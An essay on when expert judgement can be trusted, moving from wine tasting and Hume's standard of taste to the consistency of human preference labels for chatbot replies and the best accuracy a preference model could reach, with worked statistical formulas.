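Years of practice make people better at some kinds of judgement but not others. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, attributed this partly to the nature of the task. He found that livestock judges, grain inspectors, astronomers and chess masters performed well, while stockbrokers, court judges, psychiatrists and people who select staff performed poorly. Experts tend to do well if they judge things rather than human behaviour, if those things don't change while they look, and if similar problems keep coming up. It also helps if they can break a problem into parts, analyse it objectively and find out whether they were right.

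The psychologist Gary Klein had spent his career studying the successes of experts such as fire commanders, while his colleague in the field Daniel Kahneman had mostly studied people's mistakes. They expected to disagree about expert intuition, but in their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they agreed that it deserves trust only under two conditions. The situation must contain regular cues to the right answer, and the expert must have had enough opportunity to learn them through long practice with prompt and clear feedback.

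An expert's confidence is no substitute for these conditions. As a young army psychologist, Kahneman felt sure he could tell which candidates would make good officers, even though results from the training school showed his assessments were almost worthless.

Naming a grape can meet both conditions. The rats' success suggests that the cues are regular, and a student of wine can taste blind and then look at the label. Faults meet the conditions even better, because a teacher can add a known chemical to a sound wine and ask who notices. Drinkers have less opportunity to learn the proportions of grapes in a champagne, since labels often don't give them. That may be one reason experts fail to identify the proportions, though the cues may also disappear in the blend.

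Attribution meets the first condition fairly well if painters have stable habits, but it has trouble meeting the second. Students can practise on documented pictures with the names covered, but connoisseurs are needed for pictures without documents. For those, an X-ray or a chemist's report may not come for decades, if it comes at all.

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein borrow the example of a doctor who predicted which patients would develop typhoid, then felt their tongues without washing his hands between patients. His predictions came true because he was infecting the patients. Similarly, if a connoisseur wrongly attributes a painting to Giorgione and a museum accepts the attribution, the next generation will learn what a Giorgione looks like partly from that painting, so the attribution may seem right to them.

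Scoring quality is harder to check than either. When a judge gives a wine a gold medal, nothing that happens afterwards can show the medal was a mistake. The judge does learn what colleagues thought, what the wine costs and whether it wins elsewhere, and with enough practice could become very good at predicting those things. This is a real skill, and other people's verdicts can be a regular cue if they reflect much shared taste. But predicting verdicts and prices isn't the same as learning which wines are better.

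Kahneman and Klein also point out that professionals are often skilled at some of their tasks but not others, which they call "fractionated expertise". A wine judge can therefore be excellent at detecting vinegar but poor at awarding medals, and feel equally confident doing both.

Even within one task, an inconsistent expert may know a great deal. Kahneman and Klein describe a study in which Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians decide, from personality test results, whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He then built a simple statistical model of how each clinician weighed the test's 11 scales. On new cases, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. A model was unlikely to contain any knowledge its clinician lacked, but it applied the clinician's rule the same way every time.

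The clinicians' judgments varied randomly from one occasion to the next, which masked some of their skill. The same may be true of wine judges, and a model trained on their inconsistent verdicts need not reproduce the inconsistency. But Goldberg could show that the models were more accurate than the clinicians only because the patients had independent diagnoses, and there is no such check on wine medals.

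### The key in the barrel

In the eighteenth century, David Hume thought that judgements of beauty could be checked. In *Of the Standard of Taste*, he accepts that beauty exists only in the mind but denies that every feeling about it is therefore equally right, and he uses a story from *Don Quixote* to explain why.

Two of Sancho Panza's relatives taste wine from a large barrel. Both say it is good, but one says it tastes slightly of leather and the other says it tastes of iron. Everyone laughs at them, but when the barrel is emptied, there is an old key on a leather thong at the bottom.

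Hume thought these men had "delicacy", the ability to notice small ingredients in a mixture. The experiment with lemon and cloves tests almost exactly this ability. The story also shows that experts can disagree without either being wrong, since each man noticed something the other missed. But finding the key confirmed only what was in the wine, not the men's judgment that it was good.

When the question is about quality, Hume proposes a general rule of art as the equivalent of the key. The rule is drawn from works that have pleased people in many countries and ages. We show a bad critic that the rule explains why he enjoys works he already admires, then show that it applies to the work he dismissed. He must then admit that he failed to notice something.

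I don't think this works as well as the key does. A taster who denies there is iron in the barrel is wrong, but a critic can grant that a poem has every quality that usually pleases people and still truthfully say it bores him.

Hume's second standard, which doesn't depend on rules, is the joint verdict of good critics, who combine delicacy with good sense, practice, wide comparison and freedom from prejudice. He admits that such critics are rare and may be hard to tell from pretenders, but he says that whether someone is a good critic is a question of fact. Researchers can now partly test this by measuring delicacy with mixtures of smells and prejudice by swapping labels.

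Hume holds that the principles of taste are nearly the same in everyone, so practised and unprejudiced critics ought to agree. Wine judges agree only modestly, which casts doubt on his standard. He could reply that most of them aren't true critics, but that reply is empty if the only evidence against a critic is that the others disagree.

Hume's better answer is that the standard is the critics' joint verdict, not any one critic's opinion. Averaging many judges' scores can give a reliable verdict even when any two judges agree only weakly, provided their errors are independent. A single label on a preference pair is one person's verdict on one occasion, which is a very small sample of the joint verdict Hume had in mind.

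Errors are often not independent, as the poor agreement between wine competitions suggests. Hume also saw that envy, friendship and fashion can distort opinion within a small circle, so he put more trust in admiration that lasts. Homer pleased readers in ancient Athens and still pleased them in Paris and London two thousand years later. Readers so far apart are unlikely to share the same prejudices, so what their pooled verdicts have in common is more likely to come from the poems.

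Later readers' judgments of Homer aren't completely independent of earlier ones. People in London read him partly because earlier readers had admired him, copied his poems and taught them in schools. If familiarity and visible popularity can affect which paintings and songs people like or choose, they can also help to keep a poet famous.

One of Hume's own examples has also fared badly under the test of time. He thought that ranking John Bunyan with the essayist Joseph Addison was as absurd as calling a pond as large as the ocean. Bunyan's *The Pilgrim's Progress* probably has far more readers today than anything by Addison. Hume could answer that time has corrected the critics of his day, as it should under his theory. But then nobody can be sure at any given time that the joint verdict is final.

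Hume claims less for his standard than this example might suggest. He says we forget the idea that all tastes are equal only when two works are very far apart in quality. This fits the Chopin Competition, where jurors easily distinguished the best pianists from the worst but had trouble distinguishing those in between. Most wines at a competition are probably close in quality, so disagreement about their medals is weak evidence against Hume's view.

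He also accepts that some differences in taste are nobody's fault. Some people prefer comedy and others tragedy, some like plain writing and others ornament, and he sees no standard that could decide between them. He suggests that a reader's favourite author might be Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. A reader whose taste changed this slowly would still give consistent answers if retested after a week.

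## How consistent are the people who judge AI outputs?

Hardly anyone has asked people to judge the same pair of chatbot replies twice. *Rating Roulette* (2025), a paper on language models as judges, notes that existing benchmarks contain no data on whether their human annotators would give the same judgment again. So we know more about how consistently wine judges score the same wine than about how consistently people choose between the same two replies, although developers train models on millions of such choices.

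### Asking the same people again

The most direct test of consistency is a small one in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026). Eighty-seven people compared pairs of replies to questions they had asked ChatGPT. One reply in each pair could draw on personal details about the participant, and the other couldn't. Three days later, ten of the participants judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same reply as before in 51 of 75 comparisons (68 per cent).

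Participants matched their first choice 73.9 per cent of the time if they had called one reply much better, but only 58.6 per cent of the time if they had called it slightly better. They could also say that two replies were about the same, and did so in 18 per cent of the judgements in the main study. Someone who answered at random, with that share of ties, would match an earlier preference only about 41 per cent of the time. Because ties were allowed, some of the mismatches may be slight preferences that became ties, which is a milder inconsistency than a reversal.

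With only 75 comparisons, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57 to 77 per cent, and the real uncertainty is larger because the comparisons came from just ten people. The gap between slight and strong preferences could easily be due to chance, but it led the researchers to test their preference model only on strong preferences, so its accuracy of 72.8 per cent isn't comparable with scores on ordinary data. They had also picked pairs of replies that differed substantially, and people may well be less consistent when replies are more alike.

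Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbot replies on a 100-point scale. They looked for cases where one person had happened to rate the same or nearly the same exchange more than once. Of 683 pairs of repeat ratings, 136 differed by at least 15 points. One person typed "Hello", got a standard offer of help, and rated this exchange 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave ratings of 87 and 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

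Ghafouri and colleagues think these two people were inconsistent for different reasons. Nobody has much of an opinion about a greeting, but people usually give one when asked, even if they have none. Political scientists have called such answers "non-attitudes" since the 1960s, when Philip Converse found that many people's answers to the same political question months apart were barely related. The reply about Kanye West gives people something to judge, but it can seem balanced or evasive, and the rating depends on which comes to mind. Both cases add occasion noise to the data. Discarding ratings of greetings would lose nothing, while a clearer question might make ratings of replies like the one about West more consistent.

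These examples are more convincing than the paper's overall rates, which are hard to reconcile. The reported average difference across all 683 pairs was 23.7 points. For that to be true, the inconsistent fifth of the pairs would have to differ by almost 60 points on average, but the exact repeats among them differed by 35.

In a second dataset, people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot were. The more consistent half gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the rest, and Ghafouri and colleagues infer that inconsistency makes the average rating more lenient. The gap could also arise because people who rate nearly everything close to 100 have little room to contradict themselves, just as a judge who gives every wine a silver medal looks perfectly reliable.

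People are more consistent on some tasks. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), eight annotators rated how similar the two chatbot replies in each pair were on a five-point scale. They later rated some pairs again, with the replies in the opposite order. The table also gives Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between people that is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance.

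| Kind of similarity | Same rating on repeat | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 16 of 24 | 0.373 |
| Meaning | 19 of 24 | 0.329 |
| Form | 18 of 24 | 0.606 |

No repeat rating differed from the original by more than one point, but two different annotators also came that close about 80 per cent of the time, which makes the result less impressive. Still, the annotators were fairly consistent, and on meaning they agreed with themselves much better than with each other. We can learn little about preferences from the study, since nobody had to say which reply they liked. With paintings, too, people agree better on some descriptions than on liking.

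Consistent annotators may also interpret the same question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one person may take "helpful" to mean informative and another, emotionally supportive. Both would give consistent answers when retested, so their disagreement would look like private taste. Clearer instructions might resolve it, though they wouldn't resolve a disagreement about Merlot.

*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes tying annotators' pay to how often they repeat their own judgements, on the grounds that a committed annotator should be consistent. Hodgson and Cao started from a similar premise about wine judges but came to doubt it when so many experienced judges failed their test. If the inconsistency comes from the task, this scheme would penalise conscientious annotators for close calls. It could also encourage them to follow an easily repeated rule, such as always choosing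 the longer reply, that has little to do with what they like.

### Do raters agree with each other?

There is much more evidence on whether judges agree with each other. In 2022 the AI company Anthropic released a large dataset of human preferences between chatbot replies, which researchers still use. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers and its annotators agreed about 63 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. The annotators were not specialists and the chatbots of 2022 were poor by today's standards, so one might expect more agreement among professionals judging newer models.

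Peng, Bigham and Wu (2025), in *DesignPref*, tested that expectation on visual design. Twenty designers, each with at least a year of professional experience, compared the same 600 pairs of mobile app screens produced by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, two designers picked the same screen 62.4 per cent of the time, almost exactly the figure for Anthropic's annotators.

Krippendorff's alpha for these choices was 0.248, which means the designers disagreed about a quarter less often than if they had guessed. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected from chance. The designers disagreed 37.6 per cent of the time and chance would produce 50 per cent, so alpha is 1 − 0.376/0.5, or about 0.25.

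The designers agreed most about forms (72 per cent) and least about screens such as logins, media players and cameras (54 to 57 per cent). A form has one obvious purpose, and designers can probably recognise when a layout interferes with it. This resembles the finding that wine judges are more consistent about bad wines than good ones, although nobody asked the designers to judge any pair twice, so their individual consistency is unknown.

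Some of their disagreement may be noise from rushing, since the researchers planned about 90 minutes for the 600 pairs, or nine seconds each. But personal taste must account for part of it. Peng and colleagues found that models trained on one designer's choices predicted that designer's choices better than a model trained on twenty times as many choices from the whole group.

The designers also differed in how they used the scale. One chose the "much better" options in 0.2 per cent of comparisons and another in 94 per cent. Keeping only strong preferences, as *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did for its tests, can therefore mean keeping mostly the judgements of people who choose those options often. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) finds that taking strength into account hardly improves agreement, with an alpha of 0.265. Its other agreement figures match those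 in *DesignPref* to three decimal places, so it probably analyses the same judgements and isn't independent confirmation.

Averaging several people's ratings makes them more reliable for chatbot replies, as it does for wine. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) compared people's preferences among text replies with their preferences among spoken ones. In both cases, they had to average about nine raters to reach a reliability of 0.80, measured by an intraclass correlation. Unlike an ordinary correlation, this measure also treats a difference in how generously raters score as disagreement. The result implies a reliability of about 0.31 for a single rater, close to Ashton's consensus of 0.34 for wine judges, and 0.69 for the average of five. According to Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks*, most researchers use one to five raters per item.

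The average of enough votes can be very reliable. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a test of how much people like advertisements inside chatbot replies, randomly split its votes into halves and estimated people's preferences from each. The two sets of estimates had a reliability of about 0.97. As with the abstract paintings, though, a reliable average may not predict any one person's vote well.

Some people who rate AI outputs are more consistent than wine judges. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine annotators rated 300 replies, and the average correlation between two annotators' ratings was 0.967. People can't agree this closely unless each of them would also give nearly the same ratings a second time, so each annotator must have been more consistent than the average professional in any field Ashton reviewed. The agreement could be this high because the replies ranged from plainly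 right to plainly wrong, or because the annotators followed strict rules.

### Swapping people's choices

Wu tested whether annotators would notice if their choices were switched. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies and explained some of their choices in writing. For four of the pairs, the page that asked for an explanation presented the reply they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants didn't object to 91 per cent of these 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 didn't object to any.

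This is called choice blindness. Petter Johansson and colleagues first demonstrated it in 2005 by swapping photographs of faces, and people missed 87 per cent of the swaps as they happened. Wu takes the new result, together with an experiment on deliberately corrupted labels, as evidence that people construct their preferences while answering, so the labels partly reflect how they were asked.

Missing a swap doesn't show that the first choice was random. Participants had to remember the wording of an unfamiliar text to notice the swap, with only one reply on the screen, but they would only have to read both replies and react as before to make the same choice again. Someone could choose the same reply every day for a week and still miss the swap, or notice every swap and change their mind the next morning.

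The participants' explanations suggest that many of the original choices had reasons behind them. In 34.5 per cent of the swaps, people didn't mention the swap but praised something in the reply they had originally chosen. In 21 per cent, they praised something found only in the reply they had rejected. Most of the other explanations were too vague to match to either reply. Language models sorted the explanations, so these percentages are approximate. Some people may have noticed a swap without mentioning it, perhaps because they assumed the website had made a mistake. When answers to a later questionnaire are included, 40 per cent of participants showed some awareness of the swaps.

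A better design would ask people to choose again from the original pairs. It would include pairs that were never swapped, because a swap can itself change people's preferences. In earlier research that Wu cites, people who were misled about which face they had chosen carried the false preference into later choices.

The experiment is much stronger evidence against trusting the reasons people give. Some participants sincerely explained the merits of a reply they had rejected a moment earlier. The designers in *DesignPref* also explained their choices, some favouring calm screens and others dense ones. Those explanations may be accurate, but the success of the personal models is better evidence that the designers' tastes differ.

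### A wall at 66 per cent

The largest of these studies is HUMAINE, in which people talk to two anonymous chatbots about whatever they like, compare them on four qualities and pick an overall winner. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) introduced it with 23,404 participants and 28 models. By June 2026, according to Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, it covered 51 models and 116,536 conversations, and 23,707 people in Britain and the United States had cast 50,769 votes with a clear winner.

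Prolific, the company that runs the study, tried to predict those votes from the conversations. Its researchers measured features such as length, structure and flattery, had a language model score the quality of the replies, and trained predictors on the results. Accuracy reached about 66 per cent, and adjusting the predictors changed it by no more than half a point. Accuracy was the same for people whose votes were not used in training.

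The researchers then tried three more ways to predict the votes. They asked a language model to read both conversations and name the winner, sometimes with the participant's past reasoning as a guide, which changed the accuracy by about a point. They also looked for hidden groups of voters with different preferences, but this didn't improve the predictions. Finally, they had a model study the votes and suggest reasons for them, such as a reply naming its sources or committing to a recommendation. When they scored conversations for these features without revealing the winners, the predictions became 1.4 points worse. The model had produced convincing reasons for choices it had already been shown, much as people did in the swapping experiment.

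Prolific says that only a retest could show whether the remaining third is real signal that nobody has managed to extract or inconsistency in people's judgments. It plans to run one but hadn't done so by the time of the report. None of the attempts it describes involved training a large preference model directly on the conversations, so a different kind of model might get past 66 per cent.

Most of the errors came on close calls. When people clearly preferred one output, the measured gap in quality was more than twice as large as in close calls, and prediction was easy. The Chopin jurors had the same trouble with middling pianists.

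The votes do contain some shared taste. Wins for the more effective reply outnumbered wins for a less effective but longer or more flattering one by about 2.5 to 1, although a language model judged effectiveness and flattery. Prolific makes the stronger claim that people mostly agree on which reply is better once they pick a winner. HUMAINE can't test this directly, because each participant has their own conversations and no two people judge the same pair.

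### Stable styles of judging

Knowing who was voting helped Prolific predict the pattern of that person's ratings, but not which chatbot would win. In about 42 per cent of votes, nearly all the ratings favoured the same chatbot. In another 41 per cent, the winner led on some qualities and tied on the others. In the remaining 17 per cent, the person rated the losing chatbot higher on at least one quality. People who showed a particular pattern once were on average 2.7 times as likely as chance to show it again, even on unrelated subjects. Age, country, education and ethnicity together explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in how people judged.

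The 2.7 figure must partly reflect the rarer patterns, because a pattern that makes up 42 per cent of votes can't occur at more than 2.4 times its usual rate. A stable style may also come from something other than taste. Some people may choose the same side for every question on a form, much as music judges seem to fit their separate marks to an overall impression. Others may be reluctant to call a tie. Participants as a whole found some ratings much harder than others, and Prolific reports ties in 10 per cent of overall verdicts but 65 per cent of verdicts on trust, ethics and safety.

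The failure to personalise predictions is weak evidence that private taste doesn't matter, because HUMAINE has only about two decisive votes per person. *DesignPref* trained each designer's model on 360 choices. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) did improve predictions in *What's in My Human Feedback?* by learning how much each annotator cared about particular features, from only a few examples per person.

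They used a dataset in which one model had written several replies that deliberately expressed different values, so people could disagree about more than which chatbot was more capable. Movva and colleagues also found that groups of raters can want opposite things. Reddit users rewarded jokes and informality, while the annotators of Anthropic's dataset and PRISM marked them down. Pooling such datasets weakens the preference signal even if every rater is consistent.

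### Do 65 and 66 per cent measure the same thing?

Prolific offers one explanation for this limit on prediction. Its researchers analysed the five ratings each participant gave and found that a single underlying factor explained 65 per cent of the variance. They conclude that most of a rating is one general impression, which is the most a predictor can recover, and that the match between 65 and 66 is "probably not a coincidence".

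But the two percentages measure different things. The 65 per cent reflects how closely a person's five ratings move together, and the 66 per cent is how often a model correctly predicts the winner. If everyone tossed a coin and gave all five ratings to whichever chatbot the coin picked, one factor would explain all of the variance, but no model could do better than 50 per cent. If instead the five ratings were unrelated to each other but each could be predicted perfectly from the text, no factor would explain more than about a fifth of the variance, yet a good enough model could be right every time.

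Variance explained and accuracy are also measured on different scales, because guessing explains none of the variance but is still right 50 per cent of the time. If preferences and predictions follow bell curves, a model that explained 65 per cent of the variance in how strongly people preferred one chatbot over another would predict the winner correctly about 80 per cent of the time. An accuracy of 66 per cent corresponds to explaining only about 23 per cent of the variance. The similarity between the 65 and 66 per cent figures is therefore not evidence that 66 per cent accuracy is a limit.

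Prolific also has a commercial interest in the answer, because it sells access to human raters. Its *Not every gap in your model needs the same kind of human* advertises people chosen for their "taste", which it describes as something automation can't fake. A finding that machines can't predict human votes suits that business. Prolific deserves credit for publishing its failed attempts and admitting that it lacks a retest, but outside researchers should repeat the analysis. They might also recruit participants elsewhere, since *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* and *Aligning to Illusions* both used Prolific.

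## What is the best score a perfect predictor could reach?

Prolific's predictors picked the winning chatbot about 66 per cent of the time. How good that is depends on the noise ceiling, the best score any predictor could reach. The idea comes from neuroscience. *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses* explains that noise in brain scans limits how accurate any model of the brain's responses can be. *Implicit racial biases*, a study of American cities, applies the same reasoning to psychological tests.

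No predictor can anticipate occasion noise, and a predictor can account for private taste only if its input identifies the judge. The highest possible score on a set of verdicts is therefore lower for a predictor that uses only shared taste, which is the most a standard preference model can learn, than for one that also uses each judge's private taste.

### Why the ceiling is a square root

Suppose we want to predict Ana's scores for a hundred wines using only Ben's scores for the same wines. Our predictions will correlate with Ana's scores at the level of consensus between judges, say 0.34. But Ben's scores also contain his private taste and occasion noise, which have nothing to do with Ana. If we knew exactly how much judges in general like each wine, we could predict Ana's scores better than Ben's scores do.

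We can work out how much better by calling the correlation between shared taste and one judge's scores *r*, and assuming it is the same for both judges. Shared taste is the only thing that connects Ana's scores to Ben's, so their scores correlate at *r* × *r*. Consensus is therefore *r* squared, and *r* is the square root of consensus. For a consensus of 0.34, *r* is about 0.58.

We get the same answer from the variances S, P and O of shared taste, private taste and occasion noise. Shared taste and Ana's scores have a covariance of S, and their standard deviations are √S and √(S + P + O). Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives:

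best correlation from shared taste = √(S / (S + P + O)) = √consensus

If we know Ana's private taste as well, the same steps give:

best correlation from a judge's stable taste = √((S + P) / (S + P + O)) = √(retest reliability)

We can apply these formulas to the ratings of abstract paintings that Leder and colleagues collected. Among the women who rated by their own taste, shared taste had a variance of 0.460, private taste 1.342 and occasion noise 0.653. The total, excluding generosity and the small session effects, is 2.455. Consensus is then 0.460 / 2.455, or 0.19, and retest reliability is (0.460 + 1.342) / 2.455, or 0.73. Both are close to the correlations measured directly.

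The square roots give the highest correlation a predictor could reach with one woman's ratings. That maximum is only 0.43 if the predictor perfectly captures the taste these women shared, and 0.86 if it also captures her private taste.

### Picking the better of two

Preference models have to say which of two items a judge picked, so we need to convert these correlations into pairwise accuracy. A formula that goes back to the early twentieth century does this:

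pairwise accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(*r*) / π

The arcsine is in radians. A correlation of 0 gives 50 per cent, 0.5 gives 67 per cent, and 1 gives 100 per cent. The formula follows from Greiner's relation, which *Bayesian Estimation of Kendall's tau Using a Latent Normal Approach* (2017) gives as τ = (2/π) arcsin(*r*). Here τ is the share of pairs that are in the same order in both sets of scores, minus the share in opposite orders. Without ties, the two shares add up to 1, so the share in the same order is (1 + τ)/2.

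The conversion assumes that the predictor's scores and the judge's scores jointly follow bell curves. *Robust Estimation of Realized Correlation* (2023) includes a proof that the conversion also holds for the wider family of elliptical distributions, some of which have more extreme values. The conversion could still be quite inaccurate for a set in which a few items are dreadful and the rest are almost equally good.

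It also assumes that people choose between two paintings as if they had rated each one separately. People may be more consistent when they see both at once, in which case the true ceilings would be somewhat higher.

With those assumptions, the variances from Leder and colleagues and Ashton's averages for wine give these figures:

| Verdicts | Predicting from another judge's scores | Knowing shared taste perfectly | Knowing the judge's stable taste perfectly |
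|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract paintings | 56% | 64% | 83% |
| Wine | 61% | 70% | 75% |
| Faces | 67% | 75% | 85% |

The figures for wine are the least certain, because Ashton's two averages come from different sets of studies. If the judges in the retest studies were unusually inconsistent, the true gap would be wider than the five points between 70 and 75 per cent.

Two judges of abstract paintings would pick the same one about 56 per cent of the time, but a perfect model of their shared taste would match either judge 64 per cent of the time. A model can therefore score higher than the rate at which judges agree, although machine learning researchers often treat that rate as the ceiling. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) used a large set of simulations to argue against this in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into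 "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) reports both how well a typical rater matches the average of the others and how well an ideal model, without any rater's noise, could match that average.

A preference model that gives each painting a single score could learn shared taste perfectly and still be wrong about one pair of paintings in three. It would look weak, but making it larger wouldn't help. Adding the judge's identity as an input could raise its accuracy by up to 19 points for paintings, but only about 5 for wine.

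Developers don't seem to think about this much, although the evidence here is only two conversations reported by the writer Gwern Branwen. He asked the developer of a major image generator how much of the ratings the company was paying for reflected individual taste. The developer didn't know, and seemed never to have wondered what the ceiling was without personalisation. A senior person at a language model company gave much the same answer the next night. Calculating the ceiling takes only a few hundred repeated judgements, and it could save a company from paying for a larger model that can't do any better.

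A person's private taste is much harder to learn than the higher ceilings might suggest. In *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, Higashi (2026) trained models on public collections of ratings and tested them on people who were not in the training data. Giving a model 20 of a new person's ratings of artworks raised the correlation between its predictions and that person's other ratings by 0.092, and giving it 100 raised the correlation by 0.123. For the attractiveness of faces, 20 ratings raised it by only 0.033, from 0.590 to 0.622.

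These gains are much smaller than the gap between the two ceilings, which is 0.43 for abstract paintings and 0.18 for faces. But knowing the judge helped much more with art than with faces, as the larger gap for art would suggest.

*Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026) trained a separate model for each rater, using about 140 ratings each. The models' predictions correlated with the same rater's remaining ratings at only 0.20 to 0.40, which the paper attributes to noise and a shortage of data. If its raters were about as consistent as the women in Vienna, a perfect predictor could reach a correlation of up to 0.86 despite the noise, so most of the shortfall would come from the shortage of data or from the model.

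### Working from repeated choices

When people choose between two items instead of scoring them, we can estimate the ceiling from how often they repeat a choice. Suppose a person has a stable preference in every pair, and each label matches it with probability *q*. Two labels on the same pair agree if both match the preference or if neither does:

retest agreement = *q*² + (1 − *q*)²

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*'s small retest, people preferred the same chatbot reply as before 68 per cent of the time. That gives a *q* of 0.80, since 0.80² + 0.20² = 0.68. Someone who knew these people's preferences perfectly would match their labels 80 per cent of the time.

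The retest was small, so *q* could plausibly be anywhere from 0.69 to 0.87. It might have been higher if people had not been allowed to call a tie.

The formula also assumes that all pairs are equally difficult, and if they aren't, the ceiling is lower. Suppose people were certain about 36 per cent of the pairs and chose at random on the other 64 per cent. They would repeat their choice on all of the first group and half of the second, which again makes 68 per cent. Even the best predictor would be right on only half of the second group, so it would also score 68 per cent.

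A retest agreement of 68 per cent is therefore compatible with any ceiling from 68 to 80 per cent. If the differences between replies follow a bell curve, the ceiling is about 76 per cent by the arcsine formula. It also falls slightly below 80 per cent when the formula for *q* is applied separately to the study's slight and strong preferences. This gives values of 0.71 and 0.85, which average 0.79 across all the comparisons.

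The same reasoning applies to agreement between different people. Here *q* is the chance that a randomly chosen judge picks the option most judges would pick, and it is the ceiling for predicting a judge's choice from shared taste. The designers who compared app screens agreed with each other 62.4 per cent of the time, which puts that ceiling between 62 and 75 per cent, or at about 71 if the differences follow a bell curve.

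*TripScore* (2025), a paper on AI travel planning, uses a version of the formula for three possible verdicts. Its annotators agreed with each other 71.7 per cent of the time, which gives a ceiling of 83.9 per cent. Its model's verdicts matched theirs 60.3 per cent of the time, or 68.9 per cent with the underlying truth after adjusting for the annotators' noise. The paper divides 68.9 by 83.9 and concludes that the model reached about 82 per cent of the ceiling.

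That division compares the model with a typical annotator rather than with a perfect predictor, because 83.9 per cent is also how often an annotator matches the truth. A perfect predictor would always match the truth, so this calculation would give it 119 per cent of the ceiling. The proper comparison divides the unadjusted 60.3 by 83.9, which gives 72 per cent.

If each judge sees each pair only once, the labels aren't enough to work out the best score possible for a model that knows the judge. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove this for anonymous choices between two options in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*. For example, a large group might split evenly between two poems because everyone chooses at random, or because half always prefer the first poem and half always prefer the second. The labels look the same in both cases, but the best personalised predictor would score 50 per cent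 if the choices were random and 100 per cent if the preferences were fixed.

Asking the same people again would show whether judges disagree because of stable differences between them. Saravanan and colleagues show that if different judges disagree more often than one judge contradicts an earlier choice, the excess comes entirely from those differences. Repeating the question wouldn't distinguish people who are undecided from people who think the poems are equally good, so the researchers also recommend letting judges decline to choose.

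### How averaging judges raises the ceiling

The Spearman–Brown formula shows how much averaging helps. It gives the reliability of the average of *n* judges, if *c* is the consensus between any two of them:

reliability of the average = *nc* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*c*)

The average score of four wine judges with a consensus of 0.34 has a reliability of 1.36 / 2.02, or about 0.67. *SCRIBE* (2026), a paper on modelling the meaning of language, states that a perfect model would correlate with the average at the square root of that average's reliability. Here that is 0.82, which converts to a pairwise accuracy of about 81 per cent, compared with a ceiling of 70 per cent for predicting one judge from shared taste.

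Averaging more ratings raises the ceiling most when individual ratings are noisy. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), people rated how safe places looked in photographs, and a single rating had a reliability of 0.138. The highest correlation any model could reach was 0.366 with one rating per image, 0.780 with the average of ten and 0.870 with the average of twenty. The paper's model reached only 0.262, about a third of the ceiling for the ratings it had, so noisy ratings and a weak model can occur together.

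Being able to predict a group's average ratings well doesn't make its members any easier to predict. The average ratings in the Vienna study had a reliability of 0.92, so a perfect model of shared taste could correctly predict which of two abstract paintings the group liked more about 91 per cent of the time. It would be right about an individual woman's preference only 64 per cent of the time.

The formula also assumes that judges make independent errors, but wine judges on the same panel may not. If we take the correlation of 0.11 between different competitions at face value, a predictor that captured exactly what all competitions reward would correlate with the results of one of them at 0.33, a pairwise accuracy of about 61 per cent instead of 81. Part of what looks predictable within one panel may therefore not help predict results anywhere else.

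Researchers sometimes forget to adjust their estimate of the highest score a model could reach when they combine several people's labels. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had at least three experts compare each pair of long, AI-written research reports, and used the majority's choice as the label. The experts agreed with each other 71.4 per cent of the time, and the researchers treat this figure as a practical upper limit for models.

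A perfect predictor could score considerably higher than 71.4 per cent, the rate at which two experts agree. If all pairs of reports were equally difficult, that rate would mean that each expert picked the generally preferred report with a probability *q* of about 0.83. A perfect predictor would always pick that report, so it would match the majority of three experts with a probability of *q*³ + 3*q*²(1 − *q*), or about 92 per cent. If the differences between reports follow a bell curve instead, it would match the majority about 85 per cent of the time. Under either assumption, a model that scored 71 per cent on these labels would have plenty of room to improve.

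*Visual Affect Analysis* (2026) makes a similar mistake, though it does little harm to its main conclusion. It compared a vision model's predictions with people's average ratings of how images made them feel. To find the ceiling, it split the raters into two random halves and correlated their averages. That correlation is too low to be a ceiling, because both averages contain noise and each comes from fewer raters than the full group.

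The model reached at least 98 per cent of this supposed ceiling for joy, sadness, disgust and how pleasant an image felt, but only 56 to 68 per cent for how emotionally stirring it was. In one collection of images, the two halves' ratings of how stirring the images were correlated at 0.69. The formulas above give a reliability of about 0.82 for the full group's ratings and a ceiling of 0.90. The model therefore fell even further short than the paper reports, and noise in the ratings can't be the main reason for the shortfall.

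### Noise in the test and noise in the training data

Noise in test labels has a very different effect from noise in training labels. If a third of the test labels are wrong at random, a perfect predictor will score 67 per cent, and more training will not raise that score.

If a third of the training labels are wrong at random, a model can still learn the right answers. The correct label remains the more common one, so with enough examples the errors mostly cancel out. By a standard result in learning theory, the number of labels needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − 2*f*)², where *f* is the share of wrong labels. Compared with error-free labels, a model needs about 1.6 times as many if one in ten is wrong, 9 times as many if one in three is, and 25 times as many if two in five are.

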